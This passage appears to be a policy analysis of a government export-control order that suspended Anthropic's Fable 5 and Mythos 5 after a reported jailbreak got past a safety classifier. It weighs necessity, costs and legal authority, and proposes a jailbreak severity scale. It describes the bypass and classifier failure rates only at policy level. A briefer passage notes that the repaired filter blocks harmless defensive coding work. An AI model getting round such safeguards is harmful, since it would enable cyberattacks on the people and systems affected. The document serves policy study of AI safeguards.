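Preventing serious cyberattacks is a legitimate aim under any version of the proportionality test. How the government defined that aim is less clear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. That would set the tolerable risk, T, at zero, a standard no publicly available model could meet. Keeping Mythos-level abilities away from the general public is a more useful definition, because an evaluator can test whether a safeguard achieves it.

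Critics suspected another motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The official's claim would explain why the government singled out Anthropic, but it doesn't address the claim that ordinary models could produce the same output as the bypass.

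Whether the suspension passes the suitability step depends on which abilities the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked Mythos's full abilities, switching off the hosted model was a fast and effective response. But if it unlocked only what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 already offered, the order prevented almost nothing, because attackers could keep using those models.

The letter's wording fit poorly in either case. It barred a security engineer at an allied country's bank but would have let any American keep using the bypass. American attackers lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A rule based on nationality makes more sense as a response to the suspected Chinese access, but the government could have addressed that by naming the partners it distrusted. The order probably still passes this undemanding step, though only narrowly if Anthropic is right about the bypass.

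### Whether a milder measure was available

The most obvious alternative was to repair the filter, which is how the dispute ended. Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to train a new classifier and satisfy the government, so it couldn't have met a 90-minute deadline this way. It might have been able to take a cruder measure quickly, by sending every coding request to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it worked on the repair. Fable 5 already rerouted flagged requests to that model, and a classifier can recognise computer code more easily than dangerous code. Programmers would have temporarily lost the better model, but people using Fable 5 to write, study or analyse documents would have kept it. Press accounts do not mention either side proposing this, and Anthropic has not said how long it would have taken.

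The case for a partial restriction is strongest with Mythos 5. The reported bypass defeated Fable 5's extra filters, but approved Mythos users already had the model without many of those filters, so the bypass gave them nothing new. The order still cut these users off for two weeks. They included American infrastructure companies that were using the model to find and repair flaws. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access a few weeks earlier, according to Herrera and Nolan, and on June 26 it restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations while Fable 5 was still offline. As a response to the jailbreak, the order fails the necessity step for those organisations, whichever side is right about the bypass. Concern about a suspicious foreign partner might justify removing that partner, but it doesn't justify removing the other approved users.

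The government could also have ordered a brief suspension while independent testers examined the bypass. Invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. If 10 million people each lost one hour of work, worth $40, over the 18 days of controls, the suspension would have cost $400 million. If a full bypass would have caused $5 billion of expected damage in that time, and there was a 10% chance on June 12 that the bypass was that serious, the suspension's expected benefit would have been $500 million, slightly more than its cost.

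If testers could settle the question in three days, the government could suspend the model for those three days and extend the order only if they confirmed the danger:

- Cost of the first three days: $400 million × 3/18 = $67 million
- Expected cost of extending it: 10% × $333 million = $33 million
- Total expected cost: $100 million

This prevents the same expected damage at a quarter of the cost, so an automatic 18-day suspension would fail even the strict version of the necessity step. This result depends on the testers reaching the right answer. Three days is plausible for checking a specific claim, and Rasser (2026) proposes that limit in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had already completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements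 to test new models before release, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

The administration's best answer is that it tried something milder when it asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily. According to one source familiar with the government's thinking, the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had done so. A voluntary pause would have been less coercive toward the company but not much less restrictive for the public, because users would still have lost the model. A request to repair the flaw within a few days would have been milder for both, but it is disputed whether officials made a genuine offer of that kind.

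A short suspension of Fable 5 may have been necessary given what officials believed on June 12, but keeping it offline for 18 days is much harder to defend. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, and by June 16 talks were at an impasse with the controls still in place. By then the government could have compared Amazon's results with those of weaker models. If the comparison came out as Anthropic says, the suspension should have ended, unless the government had stronger evidence that remains secret.

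### Weighing the costs

Opus 4.8 was still available, so most people lost only what Fable 5 did better. The suspension did much more harm to some businesses. According to Rasser, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court that the shutdown was eroding its viability as a business. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had only a few hours to change them.

Security teams lost a tool for preventing the harm the government feared. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern was mainly that Fable 5 could write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these, but defenders use them to understand a flaw and check that a repair works. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who signed it, argued that whatever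 the report contained, it was "not worth kneecapping our defenses".

The order also affected people who had never used Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users abroad that outlasted the order. A Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free from "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to consider open-weight models. If many customers follow that advice, the order could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, because no government can suspend a model that people run on their own machines.

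Whether the benefit of the suspension outweighed these harms depends almost entirely on what the bypass let people do. If it let large numbers of people attack banks or power companies, it could have done enough damage in a few days to justify a short worldwide suspension. If weaker models could do the same things, the suspension had almost no benefit. The usual version of the test puts the burden of proof on the administration, which has not met it publicly. The administration may have had a good reason to keep the technical details secret, since publishing them could have helped attackers, but it could still have shared them confidentially with Anthropic and an independent reviewer.

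### Legal authority and procedure

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world instead of particular customers.

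The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The article casts doubt on that argument by pointing out that the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

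The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied its restrictions to all foreigners. According to the same article, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and found its authority "facially plausible". On this argument, a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. But Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public, and according to the Harvard article, the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

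The procedural criticism matters more for the test, because an order can be lawful and still disproportionate. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Even a long-standing supporter of AI oversight complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration had chosen "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

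Even when urgency justifies acting before a full review, it does not justify skipping the review afterwards. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency that could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. The order would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. The EU's rules on recalling models let the developer offer binding commitments first. Anthropic also made commitments, but only after its models had gone offline.

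### The new classifier as evidence

According to Anthropic, the improved classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick's conditions also included reporting malicious activity.

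The government conceded that a filter could be effective enough when it accepted this arrangement. That counts against a permanent ban, but it doesn't prove the suspension was unnecessary on June 12, because the new classifier did not yet exist. The order may also have made Anthropic repair the filter sooner, but nobody can check this without knowing what the company would have done if officials had given it a week.

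The 99% figure covers only one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. FAR.AI's July results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are better evidence about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole, but they date from after the repair, so they can't show how dangerous the model was in June.

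The repair also creates a problem for Anthropic's argument. If the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, blocking that work made the model less useful and hardly any safer, so the new classifier would have trouble passing the suitability step. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic can defend the extra blocks as part of its safety margin, but it probably also accepted a stricter filter to get its model back.

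Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but does not say when they reached that view. If they reached it before June 12, it would be very damaging to the government's case, because Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses these risks. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers only to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach people who shouldn't have them. It does not identify what had changed.

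### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and after Fable 5's return it published an early draft for cybersecurity. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
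- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

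The first criterion, capability gain, measures marginal risk, meaning the risk a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

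The two sides' accounts of Amazon's bypass would give it very different scores on the scale. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero, so the bypass would be CJS-0. By the account officials gave Fox Business, it would score near the top for both capability gain and breadth. Testers could resolve much of the disagreement by giving weaker models the same tasks and checking whether the technique worked on harder tasks.

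In the proportionality test, the first two scores would help estimate how much harm a jailbreak could add, and the other two would help decide how long a developer can safely take to repair it. If only one trusted company knows about a dangerous technique, the developer may have time for a careful repair. If five other companies had found the same workaround independently, as officials' account might suggest, attackers could probably find it too, leaving less time for a repair.

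The levels could also be matched to responses. Rasser proposes four, which correspond fairly well to the upper four levels of the scale, although neither Rasser nor Anthropic makes this pairing:

| Severity | Response |
|---|---|
| CJS-1, low | Repair the filter and monitor use |
| CJS-2, medium | Narrow access and keep more detailed logs |
| CJS-3, high | Restrict the model temporarily and require a repair |
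| CJS-4, critical | Issue an emergency order and begin a classified review |

Adding the scores hides some useful information. If each criterion runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and breadth and 0 for the rest has the same total as one that scores 2 on everything. The first could be catastrophic but hard to use, while the second is a moderate problem that may already be spreading. Decision-makers should therefore see all four scores as well as the total.

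Who scores a jailbreak's severity also matters, because a developer has a commercial reason to score it too low, and a competitor that reports it may have a reason to score it too high. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and set their own timetables for repairs. An independent body such as CAISI would be a better choice if it had enough staff, but Rasser puts its workforce at roughly 30.

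The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft. No government appears to have said what score would lead it to suspend a model.
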